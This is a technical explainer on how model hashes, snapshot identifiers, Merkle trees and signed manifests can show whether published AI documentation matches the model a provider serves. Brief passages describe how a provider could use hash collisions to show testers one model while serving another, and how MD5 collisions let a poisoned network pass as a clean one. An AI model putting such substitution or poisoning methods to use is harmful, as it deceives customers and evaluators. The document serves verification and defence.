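# Using model hashes and version records to show that technical documentation matches the deployed AI model

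## What has to be shown, and the basic terms

AI developers publish documents that describe a model and report how it performed in tests. They then offer the model to customers over the internet under a name, and they can change the model offered under that name at any time. Model hashes and version records are a way to check whether a document still describes the model in use. A hash is a short value calculated from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes. A version record lists which hash belonged to which version, and when. Software distributors have long published hashes so that users can check their downloads. The check is harder for an AI model that runs on the provider's machines, because the customer never has the file.

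OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, dated March 5, 2026, is a typical example of technical documentation for an AI model. It reports a score of 62.6% on HealthBench, a test built from 5,000 realistic health conversations, along with dozens of other results on safety and ability. Suppose a firm that makes software for clinics reads the card in March, builds a product on the model, and still calls the same model name in September. The firm needs to know whether the 62.6% score still applies to the model it is using.

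The model's name alone does not show that the card describes the deployed version. The card calls the model gpt-5.4-thinking, while OpenAI's developer page, *GPT-5.4*, lists two names that customers can call: gpt-5.4 and gpt-5.4-2026-03-05. The dated name is a snapshot, a fixed version that the provider promises not to change. The undated name is an alias, which the provider may point at different versions over time. The snapshot's date matches the card's, so the card probably describes that snapshot, but this is a guess based only on the date. In the card, OpenAI also compares the model with the "latest versions" of earlier models and warns that their figures may differ slightly from those published at launch. Some of that difference is ordinary variation between test runs, but the phrase "latest versions" suggests that those models have had more than one version under the same name.

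### The basic terms

A modern AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a program that runs them. The *Glossary* from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, describes weights as "numerical parameters within an AI model" that help determine its output. Training repeatedly adjusts them in response to examples. Strictly, weights are only one kind of learned parameter, but the word is commonly used for all of them. Training a released model a little further changes its weights, and so does storing the same numbers at lower precision to save memory.

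Customers never deal with weights on their own. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that their definitions often remain ambiguous and inconsistent, particularly at the boundary between "model" and "system". They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture, and a system of the model plus other components, including an interface. For a model that a provider hosts, the deployed system is everything that produces an answer for a user:

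- the weights
- the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model reads
- the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the provider places ahead of the user's text
- the filters that block some requests or answers
- the routing that decides which model handles a request
- the serving software that runs all of this

The boundary between the model and the system around it has practical consequences. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues recount, a court convicted the makers of a chat application, AlienChat, of producing obscene material. The court faulted the system's developer rather than the underlying model, because components around the model had drawn out the behaviour. In a milder example from the GPT-5.4 card, the rules on when the model must stop and ask for confirmation while operating a computer for a user now sit in a message sent with each request. OpenAI lists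 the ability to update these rules quickly as an advantage, and such updates do not change the weights.

Technical documentation is the written record of what a model is, how its developer built it and how it performed in tests. It includes the files that regulators may demand and the model cards or system cards that developers publish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a model card as covering such things as a model's purpose, training data, benchmark results and safety features. An undocumented update is a change to what the provider serves that no revision of this documentation records. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses the narrower term "silent update", which covers only changes that materially affect what users see. A hash cannot make this distinction because it registers any change to the weights, whether or not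 a user could notice.

A hash function takes a file of any length and computes from it a value of fixed length, the hash. SHA-256, a widely used one, returns 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. Here it is applied to two files that each contain a single character:

| Content of the file | SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6b86b273ff34fce19d6b804eff5a3f5747ada4eaa22f1d49c01e52ddb7875b4b |
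| 2 | d4735e3a265e16eee03f59718b9b5d03019c07d8b6c51f90da3a666eec13ab35 |

The two characters differ in only two of the eight bits a computer uses to store each one, but you can't tell from their hashes that they are similar. Running SHA-256 on the character 1 always gives the first value, on any machine.

Two different hashes therefore always come from two different files. Equal hashes do not strictly prove that the files are the same, because there are more possible files than hashes. Treating them as proof relies on the difficulty of finding two files with the same hash. An outsider who wants to forge a file to match a hash already on record would need about 2<sup>256</sup> attempts. A developer who controls both files and wants to prepare two sets of weights with the same hash would need only about 2<sup>128</sup>. At the Bitcoin network's 2015 rate of roughly 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> hashes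 a second, even 2<sup>128</sup> attempts would take about 36 trillion years.

The same holds for weights, although hashing a model stored in many large files takes some extra steps. Changing one number among hundreds of billions produces a completely different hash, so comparing hashes doesn't show how much has changed. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), a study of how to recognise a model's descendants after further training, counts this as a weakness because the hash stops matching after any modification. For documentation it is an advantage, because test results apply only to the exact version tested and can't be assumed to hold for a similar one.

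A hash does not show who computed it, but a digital signature can show who signed it. The signer holds a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the hash of a message to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. A system card is also a file with its own hash, so a developer can sign a short statement that pairs the hash of the weights with the hash of the card. Unless someone steals the key, nobody else can forge the statement and the developer cannot plausibly disown it later, but the signature does not prove that the statement is true.

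### The argument in six premises

To get from a card published in March to an answer received in September, the method relies on six premises. Each can fail separately.

1. The version name picks out one model. If the provider has pointed the name at something else since March, the customer and the card are concerned with different models.
2. Equal hashes mean equal weights. If they did not, a provider could swap the weights and go on showing the old hash.
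3. The hash covers what determines behaviour. If a system prompt or a filter lies outside the hashed files, the answers can change while the hash stays the same.
4. The developer wrote the documentation about the hashed version. Otherwise the test results belong to some other version, and the hash lends them a precision they lack.
5. The developer recorded the hashes when it claims to have done so, and no change escaped the record. A developer able to backdate or omit an entry could erase a version that served customers all summer.
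6. The hashed model is the one that answers. If another model answers, the record may be perfectly accurate about a file in storage and irrelevant to the customer.

The conclusion is that the model in use in September is the one the March documentation describes, and that the test results apply to it as well as they did before.

A customer who knows the hash does not need the first premise, because the hash then serves as the name. The second premise depends only on the hash function and is by far the safest of the six. The others depend on engineering, record-keeping, and how much the customer has to trust the provider.

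For premise 4 to hold, the link between the card and the model has to exist at the moment of testing. Releasing them on the same day does not establish it. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on further training of DeepSeek's V4 models, describes a pipeline that writes a small file each time it puts a model into service, recording which weights are served at which address. A tester can pass that file to the evaluation software, but the step is optional. If the tester skips it, the evaluation still produces scores, but the system can no longer trace them automatically to particular weights, and someone reading only the scores would not see that the link is missing.

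Premise 5 concerns time. A developer's own log is weak evidence for it because whoever keeps a log can usually rewrite it. An anchor is stronger evidence. It is a record of the hashes of the model and its documentation, fixed in time by a party the developer does not control. Premise 6 is the hardest for an outsider to check. The model name returned with an answer is the provider's own assertion. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found none that lets an outsider connect an answer to the evaluation of the model that produced it.

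The same kind of argument can show that a model changed while its documentation did not. Suppose the September record has a different hash of the weights from the March record, but the same hash of the documentation. Then the weight files changed and the documents did not. Inferring the change does not require premise 2, because different hashes always mean different files. It does require an honest and complete record of what the provider served, and it does not show whether the change mattered, since saving the same numbers in another file format also produces a new hash.

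### Identity, truth and quality

People often conflate three questions when they ask whether a model is "still the same". Identity concerns whether the model in use is the one the developer documented. Truth concerns whether the documentation is correct. Quality concerns whether the model is still good enough for its purpose. A hash can be used to check only identity.

Comparing hashes can reveal that a model is mislabelled. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers published many intermediate versions saved during training. Before using any of these versions, it hashed each one's weights. The check failed for one model, Pythia-2.8B. A widely copied version labelled "standard" had the same weights as a version from a separate branch, which developers had trained on data with the duplicates removed. Without the check, the paper could have compared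 a model with itself and reported the result as a finding about training data. The hashes showed only that the two labels shared one set of weights. A separate audit determined which label was wrong by tracing the files back through five generations of copies.

The second step already depends on whether the document is true. A valid hash and a developer's signature don't establish this, because a false document can have both. *Training Leaves Traces* similarly notes that model cards depend on the honesty of distributors, who can falsify them when they pass a model on. Checking a reported score requires repeating the test, and a hash helps indirectly by fixing which weights the test must use. If a second laboratory gets 55% where the card reports 62.6%, and both used weights with the same hash, the developer cannot claim that the laboratory tested a different version. The gap must come from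 the test set-up, chance, or an incorrect figure in the card.

A model's quality and its identity can change independently. In the essay *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates*, the research organisation TAIRC imagines a public agency that tests a model on Friday, repeats the test on Monday and gets materially different answers. The provider may have updated the model or revised a safety policy, the agency's test may be flawed, or the difference may be due to chance. Matching hashes of the weights that served the requests on both days would rule out an update to the weights, but none of the other explanations. If the hashes differed, the agency would know that the weights had changed, but not whether the model had improved. An update can improve a model on most tasks and still, as TAIRC points out, invalidate the results of a university study of how the old version refused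 requests.

It is easy to misjudge even whether a change made a model better or worse. TAIRC cites Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou's comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Code from the later versions at first seemed less likely to run, but it did better after the researchers corrected superficial formatting.

A model can become less adequate even if its weights stay the same, because the world around it changes. The GPT-5.4 card includes tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads through a tool, such as an email. The model scored 0.998 out of 1 on such attacks through connected services. OpenAI adds that the test attacks come from the same data it used in training, so the score does not represent resistance to new ones. If attackers invent a new technique in July, then even with the same hash and a card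 whose figures are all still correct, the model may deserve less trust in September than it did in March.

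## Version names, snapshots and content hashes

The first premise is that the version name refers to only one model. Whether this is true depends on the kind of name. Customers use a hosted model through its API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, and each request includes an identifier for the model. The four kinds of identifier in use differ in who can change which model they refer to and whether an outsider could notice the change.

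| Identifier | Example | Who can change what it refers to | Whether an outsider could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product name | GPT-5 | The developer, and any company that hosts the model | Only from announcements or from changes in the answers |
| Alias | deepseek-chat | The provider, at any time | Yes, if the provider announces each change |
| Snapshot identifier | gpt-5.4-2026-03-05 | The provider, by breaking its promise | Not from the name |
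| Content hash | The SHA-256 hash of a weight file | Nobody | Yes, by hashing the file again |

A product name such as GPT-5 covers a whole line of versions. A more specific name can still cover different copies of one model when several companies host it. Abraham and Bucknall give the example of gpt-oss-120b. Together AI discloses that it runs this model in MXFP4, a compact number format, while Groq does not disclose its format.

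When a request uses an alias, the provider's server looks up which model version the alias currently stands for and passes the request to that version. The provider can move every customer who uses the alias to a different model by editing one entry in the lookup list, with no change to the customers' own software. The server looks up a snapshot identifier in much the same way, but the provider has promised not to edit that entry.

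A content hash doesn't depend on a promise, because a replacement file has a different hash.

### What providers promise

OpenAI tells customers that snapshots let them "lock in a specific version of the model". For models released up to the spring of 2026, it usually offers both an alias and a dated snapshot. The developer page *GPT-5.5*, for example, lists the alias gpt-5.5 and the snapshot gpt-5.5-2026-04-23.

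The newest models don't follow this pattern. The section for snapshots and aliases in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has only one entry, gpt-6-astra, which OpenAI also calls the default snapshot. A customer therefore can't tell whether the name is fixed to one version or will become an alias once OpenAI releases a second. The word "snapshot" doesn't settle this, because entries from May to August in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) also use it for chat-latest, even though the model underneath "will be regularly updated", which makes chat-latest an alias by the usual definition.

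Anthropic's older models have dated identifiers, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and shorter aliases that point to the newest dated snapshot. Starting with the Claude 4.6 generation, the identifiers have no date but are still fixed. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier, and it gives each updated version a new identifier. This commitment does not cover all the software around the model, such as the safety classifiers.

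claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias and claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, although the two names have the same form. Anthropic calls it a common misconception that the undated names point to the latest version. Abraham and Bucknall, though specialists, use claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias in one passage but describe the identifiers of that generation as immutable in another. The only way to tell an alias from a snapshot is to read the provider's documentation.

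The same snapshot can also have several names. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 model is claude-haiku-4-5-20251001 on its own API and claude-haiku-4-5@20251001 on Google Cloud, and Amazon uses a third format. Anthropic has stated that models with the same snapshot date are identical on all platforms. Customers have to trust this statement. With a published hash of the weights, anyone with access to the files on each platform could check it.

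Google automatically updates some Gemini aliases to point to the newest stable version, according to documentation that Abraham and Bucknall cite. *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates* describes a scheme in which stable names ordinarily stay fixed, preview and experimental names form separate categories, and "latest" names move to new releases. Google promises advance notice if such a move would break customers' software, but a change in how often the model refuses a medical question would not necessarily count.

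Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers. Five documented an identifier that customers can pin to one version, and two published a central list of which snapshot each alias currently points to. Without that list, customers who recorded only the alias can't later work out which version they tested.

### One name, ten releases

The best-documented moving name is deepseek-chat, an alias run by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) records ten releases under this name between May 2024 and December 2025:

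| Date | Model behind deepseek-chat | What DeepSeek reported |
|---|---|---|
| May 17, 2024 | V2-0517 | Score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, up from 63.9% to 77.6% |
| June 28, 2024 | V2-0628 | Score on MATH, a mathematics test, up from 55.0% to 71.0% |
| September 5, 2024 | V2.5 | Chat and coding models merged into one |
| December 10, 2024 | V2.5-1210 | Score on MATH-500 up from 74.8% to 82.8% |
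| December 26, 2024 | V3 | New model, no scores in the entry |
| March 24, 2025 | V3-0324 | Score on AIME, a competition mathematics test, up from 39.6% to 59.4% |
| August 21, 2025 | V3.1 | One model with a "thinking" and a "non-thinking" mode |
| September 22, 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | Less mixing of Chinese and English |
| September 29, 2025 | V3.2-Exp | No scores in the entry |
| December 1, 2025 | V3.2 | No scores in the entry |

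The May 2024 entry describes an upgrade, so DeepSeek must have served at least one earlier model under the same alias. In April 2026 it pointed the alias to an eleventh release, V4-Flash, and announced that it would discontinue the alias on July 24.

The intervals between releases were uneven, with V3-0324 staying in place for 150 days and V3.1-Terminus for seven. A customer who sent the same test requests to the same model name, deepseek-chat, on December 9 and December 27, 2024 would have compared V2.5 with V3 and missed the model served in between.

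The AIME score rose by almost 20 points in a single step, so a document that gave the earlier figure would have badly understated the performance of the model in use. All the reported scores went up, but DeepSeek chose which tests to report, so the entries don't show whether the model became worse at something else.

DeepSeek announced each of these changes, so anyone who read the changelog could work out which model the name referred to on a given date. But a customer who relied on the name alone had no reason to check it, because the software kept working.

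The case also shows that one model can have two names. From September 2024, deepseek-chat and deepseek-coder both pointed to V2.5. From August 2025, deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner pointed to two modes of the same model, V3.1. If both modes used the same weight files, both names would have had the same weight hash, even though their answers could differ a great deal.

A changelog is only the provider's account and can contain mistakes. In its entry for January 20, 2025, DeepSeek introduces deepseek-reasoner as its new model R1, then says customers can use that name to call V3. The statement about V3 is almost certainly a mistake left over from the previous entry, which has the same sentence about deepseek-chat. If DeepSeek had listed each model's hash beside its name, a reader with the files could have determined which model it meant.

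### Version names that moved

A model name can refer to different models over time, even if it includes a version number. The name deepseek-v4-flash referred to three models in less than five months. DeepSeek introduced it on April 24, 2026, for a preview version of V4-Flash. On July 31, DeepSeek replaced the preview with the official release under the same name. The release had the same architecture and size but had gone through the later stages of training again. On September 10, DeepSeek retired V4-Flash and routed the name to V4.1 Flash, the first model of a new architecture.

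DeepSeek said the redirection was temporary and was meant to keep software that still used the old name working. It had not promised that the name would always refer to the same model, and in July it told customers to use deepseek-v4-flash to get the latest version. The new name, deepseek-flash, is less misleading because it contains no version number. On October 17, five weeks after its launch, deepseek-flash was switched to an updated model.

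Hosts also redirect names. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Groq's release notes for Meta's Llama models state that requests for older identifiers move automatically to newer variants. A customer of such a host may request a name that the developer treats as fixed and get a different model.

Dated names offer more protection because they usually come with a promise of stability, but the scope of that promise can be unclear. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, warns customers that "under-the-hood updates to the model" may prevent them from reproducing earlier answers. Its example uses a dated name, command-a-plus-05-2026, but Cohere does not specify whether these updates apply to models with dated names or what they change.

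On March 13, 2026, eight days after the date on GPT-5.4's system card, OpenAI fixed a small bug in the model's image encoder, the component that converts pictures into a form the model can process. OpenAI told customers that some uses involving images might improve. It lists the fix in its changelog under the alias gpt-5.4 and doesn't mention the dated snapshot, gpt-5.4-2026-03-05. Either the snapshot received the fix and its behaviour changed under a fixed name, or it didn't and the alias has behaved differently from the snapshot since March 13. Customers can't tell which from the name or the changelog. Comparing hashes from before and after the fix would help only if they covered the image encoder.

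### Identifiers computed from the content

Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing model files, keeps each model in a repository managed by Git, a program for tracking changes to files. Each saved state of the repository is called a commit. Git computes an identifier for each commit from the recorded contents of the files, the previous commit's identifier and details such as the author and time.

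A user can request a model's files by branch name or by commit identifier. The branch name, usually "main", is an alias for the newest commit. The commit identifier always refers to the same state of the repository. It stops working if the owner deletes the repository, but the owner can't make it refer to different files without finding two sets of contents with the same hash. Researchers have produced such pairs for SHA-1, the hash function Git has traditionally used, so a separate SHA-256 hash of the weights is stronger evidence if the developer might be dishonest.

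A commit identifier covers everything in the repository, which often includes the model card. If the owner corrects a spelling mistake in the card, the identifier changes even though the weights are the same. A new commit is therefore a reason to check what changed, but it doesn't by itself show that the model is new.

Replicate applies the same idea to models it runs for customers. Each version has an identifier based on a content hash, and older versions remain available through the API. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at the other providers and hosts in their sample. They reasonably take Replicate as evidence that fixed identifiers are technically feasible for a commercial service.

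They also conclude that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the served version is bit-for-bit identical to the one tested, but this is too strong a claim for an evaluator who has only the API. That evaluator can request the version with the recorded hash, and Replicate can't redefine the hash. But the evaluator never receives the files, so they can't hash them and have to rely on Replicate to run the requested version. Premise 6 therefore remains unverified, even though the content hash establishes premise 1.

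### What an API response shows

Many APIs return the model's name with each answer. In its API reference, OpenAI defines this field, "model", as the model used for the response. If the customer requests an alias, the field can contain the name of a dated snapshot.

The field is text that the provider's software puts into the response, and nothing in the response lets the customer check it against the weights. If an engineer loads the wrong files under the right name, or the provider secretly substitutes a cheaper model, the server can still return the right name. Abraham and Bucknall therefore call the field "provider-asserted". It is still worth storing because it records what the provider told the customer on a particular day. If other evidence later contradicts it, the customer can show that the provider's statement was wrong.

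OpenAI has offered a second identifier, system_fingerprint. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) explains that the fingerprint identifies the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings. OpenAI meant customers to use it with a seed, a number that makes the random choices in an answer more repeatable. If the seed, the request and the fingerprint all matched, customers could expect mostly identical answers.

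A new fingerprint could mean new weights, but it could also have a more ordinary cause. According to OpenAI, the fingerprint changes when OpenAI updates the numerical configuration of its servers, which may happen a few times a year, and when customers change their request settings. A user on OpenAI's developer forum reported in *System Fingerprint is different for the same seed and same model* that it varied even between repeated requests with the same settings. This user had hoped to use it to detect changes at OpenAI.

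An unchanged fingerprint is weak evidence too. In OpenAI's demonstration, five requests for a short news item about a journey to Mars used the same seed and returned the same fingerprint, fp_772e8125bb, but produced four different texts. More importantly, customers can't recompute the fingerprint, so they can't check that it reflects the weights. OpenAI now marks both the fingerprint and the seed as deprecated, meaning it advises against relying on them.

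Anyone can use the serving program vLLM to run a model behind an OpenAI-style API. By default, vLLM builds the fingerprint from its version number, the way it splits work between processors, and the first eight characters of a hash of its configuration. The operator can instead replace the whole fingerprint with any text or leave it out. An operator who changed the model could therefore keep showing customers the old fingerprint by copying it into the settings.

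### The case for aliases

Despite these problems, aliases are useful because customers who use them get corrections without doing anything. OpenAI ended its notice about the GPT-5.4 image fix with "No action is required". DeepSeek reported that V3.1-Terminus, which reached everyone who called deepseek-chat, produced abnormal characters less often.

The argument is strongest for security. Suppose attackers discover a new form of prompt injection in July and the provider releases a more resistant version in August. Customers on the alias are better protected the same day. If the firm that makes software for clinics has pinned the March snapshot, it remains exposed until somebody there tests the new version and changes the model name, and a small firm may not have anyone assigned to do that.

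Pinning a snapshot also just postpones a change of model. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down gpt-5-2025-08-07 on December 11, 2026, sixteen months after releasing it. After that, nobody outside OpenAI will be able to repeat a test on that snapshot, even though its name never changed. A hash would still identify the weights, but only someone who had kept a copy of the weights could run the model.

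Automatic model improvements are a disadvantage for research. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, researchers asked for a dated snapshot of the GPT-5 chat model so that its behaviour would not change "out from under published results". A fixed version was enough for their purpose, and they did not ask OpenAI to reveal the instructions it places before a conversation.

Providers can serve both groups. On December 15, 2025, OpenAI released a new dated snapshot of gpt-realtime-mini, a voice model. Customers had four weeks to test it before OpenAI moved the alias to the new snapshot on January 13, 2026, and OpenAI told them which dated name to use if they needed the previous version. OpenAI also recorded the date of the move, so anyone who had stored only the alias and the time of a request could still look up which snapshot the request should have reached.

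## How the weights of a large model are hashed

The second premise is that equal hashes mean equal weights. For this to hold, equal hashes must come from equal files, which depends on the hash function. Equal files must also load as equal weights, which depends on the file format and the program that reads the file.

### Collision resistance

NIST's *Hash Functions*, a reference page from the US standards agency, lists three properties that a cryptographic hash function should have:

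- Preimage resistance: nobody can feasibly find a file that produces a given hash.
- Second-preimage resistance: given one file, nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash.
- Collision resistance: nobody can feasibly find any two different files that share a hash.

Second-preimage resistance protects customers from an outsider who wants to swap a published model for another, because the outsider has to match a hash that already exists. Only collision resistance protects them from the provider. Without it, a dishonest provider could prepare two models before publishing anything, one that does well in tests and one that is cheaper to run. It could then keep making small changes to both until a version of the first had the same hash as a version of the second. Testers would get the first model and customers the second, and the published hash would match both.

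NIST reviewed an early attack on SHA-1 and found that it mainly affected uses such as timestamping, where one party prepares a message, a second signs it and others rely on the signature. A provider that asks an outside body to timestamp the hash of its weights is in the first party's position.

With SHA-256, finding a collision takes far fewer attempts than a forgery because the number of pairs of files grows much faster than the number of files. A provider that hashes 2<sup>128</sup> variants of its models can compare about 2<sup>255</sup> pairs. Each pair has a 1 in 2<sup>256</sup> chance of matching, so the provider has a good chance of finding a match. NIST therefore rates SHA-256 at 128 bits of security against collisions, half the length of the hash.

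NIST's rating of SHA-256 against second preimages falls slightly for long files, because it equals 256 minus the base-2 logarithm of the file's length in 64-byte blocks. A 140 GB file has about 2.2 billion such blocks, so its rating is about 225 bits. Finding a collision would still take far less computation than finding a second preimage, and nobody has published a collision for the full SHA-256.

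### Why MD5 and SHA-1 do not suffice

MD5, which produces 128-bit hashes, and SHA-1, which produces 160-bit hashes, are both vulnerable to the relevant attack, a chosen-prefix collision. The attacker chooses two different files and computes a short string of bytes to append to each. The extended files have the same hash, and they still do if the attacker adds identical data to the end of both.

For model files, the attacker also needs somewhere to put the extra bytes that won't affect the model. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), a security firm's review of the widely used safetensors file format, found that anyone could append arbitrary data to a safetensors file without making it invalid.

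With MD5, a chosen-prefix collision takes about 2<sup>39</sup> steps, which an ordinary computer can easily do. An attacker can use one to produce a clean and a poisoned neural network with the same size and MD5 hash. For SHA-1, the developers of Git cite a 2020 attack that takes about 2<sup>63</sup> steps. Renting the processors for it cost roughly $45,000 at the time, little compared with the cost of training a large model. NIST has not allowed SHA-1 for digital signatures since the end of 2013.

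MD5 is still used to check model files. A copy of the code for Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building on its Llama models, checks downloads with MD5. Comments in the code mark this use as not for security and include a note to switch to SHA-256. *Lagged Coupling*, the study that found mislabelled Pythia models, used MD5 for its own audit log. MD5 will detect a damaged download or an accidentally overwritten file, but it offers no protection if the person who prepared the files is under suspicion.

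According to Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*, the company's software names small files tracked by Git with a 40-character SHA-1 hash and large files with a 64-character SHA-256 hash. Commit identifiers have 40 characters, the same length as a SHA-1 hash.

The commit *Adding safetensors variant of this model* in EleutherAI's Pythia-2.8B repository stores a three-line text file, called a pointer, instead of the weights themselves. The pointer contains the file format version, the SHA-256 hash of the weight file (beginning ab496f1c) and its size, 5,684,693,096 bytes. The commit identifier is a SHA-1 hash that covers the weights only indirectly, through the SHA-256 hash in the pointer.

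The SHA-256 hash of each weight file is safer to record than the commit identifier, because an attacker who could make one commit identifier stand for two sets of contents would not need a SHA-256 collision. Git has protections against the known attacks, and its developers plan to make SHA-256 the default for new repositories in version 3.0, but as of March 2025 they had not set a release date.

### From one file to a manifest

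A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 2 bytes, has 140 GB of weights. If they are all in one file, SHA-256 reads the file in blocks of 64 bytes and combines each block with the result so far, which takes about 2.2 billion steps. Each step needs the result of the one before, so the steps can't run in parallel on several processors.

Developers usually split a model this large into several files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) reports that Hugging Face recommends weight files of around 20 GB and sets a limit of 50 GB. At the recommended size, the example model would fill seven files. A working copy also needs a configuration file and tokenizer files.

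To cover all these files with a single hash, the developer hashes each file, lists the hashes beside the file names in a manifest, and then hashes the manifest. That final hash changes if anyone alters, removes or renames a listed file. Anyone can check one of the seven weight files against its entry in the manifest without reading the other six.

A single signature on the manifest is stronger than a separate signature on each file because it covers the specific combination of files. Red Hat points out that with separate signatures, users could mix files that are individually genuine but do not belong together. For example, a tokenizer from March and weights from September would both pass the check, even if no one had ever tested them together.

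A manifest hash is reproducible only if everyone who computes it follows the same rules for writing the list. Two people with identical files would get different manifest hashes if one listed the files alphabetically and the other listed them by size.

### Merkle trees

A manifest lets a user check a single file, but the user still has to read all 20 GB of it. A Merkle tree lets the user check much smaller pieces.

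Suppose the developer cuts the 140 GB of weights into about 34 million blocks of 4 KB (4,096 bytes). A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so the hashes of all the blocks total about 1.1 GB. That is too much to publish conveniently, so the developer hashes the hashes. 4 KB holds 128 of them, and each group of 128 forms a node of the tree. Hashing every node gives a much shorter list, and the developer repeats the process until one hash, the Merkle root, is left.

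| What the hashes cover | Number of hashes | Total size | Nodes needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks of weights | 34,179,688 | 1.09 GB | 267,029 |
| First level of nodes | 267,029 | 8.5 MB | 2,087 |
| Second level | 2,087 | 67 KB | 17 |
| Third level | 17 | 544 bytes | 1 |
| Fourth level | 1 (the root) | 32 bytes | |

To check one block, a user hashes it and looks for the result in the first-level node that should contain it. The user then hashes that node, looks for the result in the node above, and continues up to the root. This requires computing five hashes over about 17 KB of data instead of hashing all 140 GB. Software can check weights the same way, piece by piece, as a server loads them.

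The number of hashes combined in each node is a design choice. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes the more common form, which combines two hashes at a time. With 34 million blocks, this form has 26 levels instead of four. A proof for one block is shorter, at 26 neighbouring hashes (832 bytes), but takes more steps to check. In both forms, processors can hash different blocks at the same time. If one block changes, only the hashes on the path from that block to the root need updating.

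Unlike an ordinary SHA-256 hash, a Merkle root can be the same for two different files even if nobody has broken SHA-256. In the example, the 1.1 GB list of block hashes could itself be a file. If someone cut that file into 4 KB blocks and built a tree by the same rules, its blocks would be the first-level nodes of the original tree, and both trees would end in the same root. The shorter file would be useless as a model, but a sound design should rule this out, either by recording the file's length with the root or by treating blocks and nodes differently.

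*XET* (Denis, 2025), a draft specification of the storage system that Hugging Face now uses for large files, gives the hash function one fixed key for data and another for the nodes of the tree. Xet also splits each file at points determined by its content, into pieces averaging roughly 64 KB. Inserting one byte near the start of a file therefore leaves most pieces unchanged, whereas with cuts at fixed positions it would shift all the later data and change every later block hash.

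A file on Hugging Face can have two different hashes that look alike. Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview* explains that a pointer to a Xet file keeps the SHA-256 hash and adds a Xet hash. Both have 64 characters, but Xet computes its hash with the BLAKE3 hash function and a tree. Anyone who compares a Xet hash with a recorded SHA-256 hash will find a mismatch even if the file is unchanged. A record should therefore name the hashing method along with the value, including the block size and tree layout if the method uses a tree.

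### Signed manifests

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has published a standard format for signed manifests. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature file that contains the list of files with their hashes, an optional section for notes, and a digital signature over the whole manifest. The signature is detached, or stored in a separate file beside the model, so the developer can sign the model without changing or repackaging it. One manifest can cover weights, configuration, tokenizer and datasets.

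Developers can sign with a bare key, a self-signed certificate, or a certificate from a company's own certificate authority or a public one. With a bare key, users need another way to find out whose key it is.

The other option is keyless signing through Sigstore, an open-source signing project. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the signer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then enters the signature and the certificate in a public log. The company can monitor this log for models that a rogue employee signs in its name.

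Red Hat demonstrates the format with Granite 3.2, a small language model from IBM. The user downloads the model, signs the folder and verifies the signature. The user then deletes one configuration file, config.json, and the next check fails with the message "Signature mismatch". The weights have not changed, so a failed check alone does not show that they were updated. To see what changed, the user has to compare the manifest entries with the files.

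The demonstration also shows why verifiers should check who signed. Anyone who downloads Granite can sign their copy. A valid signature from a Red Hat engineer's account would show that the folder has not changed since that engineer signed it, but not that IBM released those files. The verification command therefore requires the expected signer's identity.

Large companies that publish models support the format. Two of the four people who announced it work at NVIDIA, and the four thank contributors from IBM, Google, Meta and Microsoft, among others. But contributing to a format is a weaker commitment than signing every released model. Sigstore also proposes that sites such as Hugging Face check signatures when a developer uploads a model and show the result on the model's page.

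All of this applies most directly to downloadable models. A provider can use the same format for weights it does not release, but its customers could verify only the signature on the manifest, since they have no files to compare with the manifest.

### How long hashing takes

Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters that takes up 8.6 GB in their tests, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor (CPU), depending on the hash function. At the slowest speed, the 140 GB example would need about seven minutes. This fits the estimate in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) that SHA-256 can take several minutes for a 100 GB model.

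Hashing the weights for a few minutes is practical when a provider does it once, at a model's release, but it becomes a burden if the provider checks the weights every time it starts a server or if it serves many variants. Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, estimate that a company may have to verify dozens of variants a day, which could take hours of processor time.

Sentry, Gan and Ghodsi's system, moves the hashing to the GPU, the type of processor that runs most large models. Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, thousands of small tasks each hash one block of 8,192 bytes. A second program combines these hashes in pairs until only the root hash is left. Because Sentry hashes the weights where the model will use them, the root hash also reflects any changes made to them between the disk and the GPU.

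Sentry was up to 269 times faster than the CPU with SHA-3, a newer family of hash functions. With SHA-256, it was at most 30 times faster on the same GPU and about 52 times faster on a more powerful one. The gain was smaller mainly because modern CPUs have built-in instructions for SHA-256, which made the CPU much faster at it than at SHA-3. The comparison also favours Sentry because the CPU hashed the model in sequence, while the GPU used a tree. The test machine's CPU would have done better computing a tree on all 64 of its cores.

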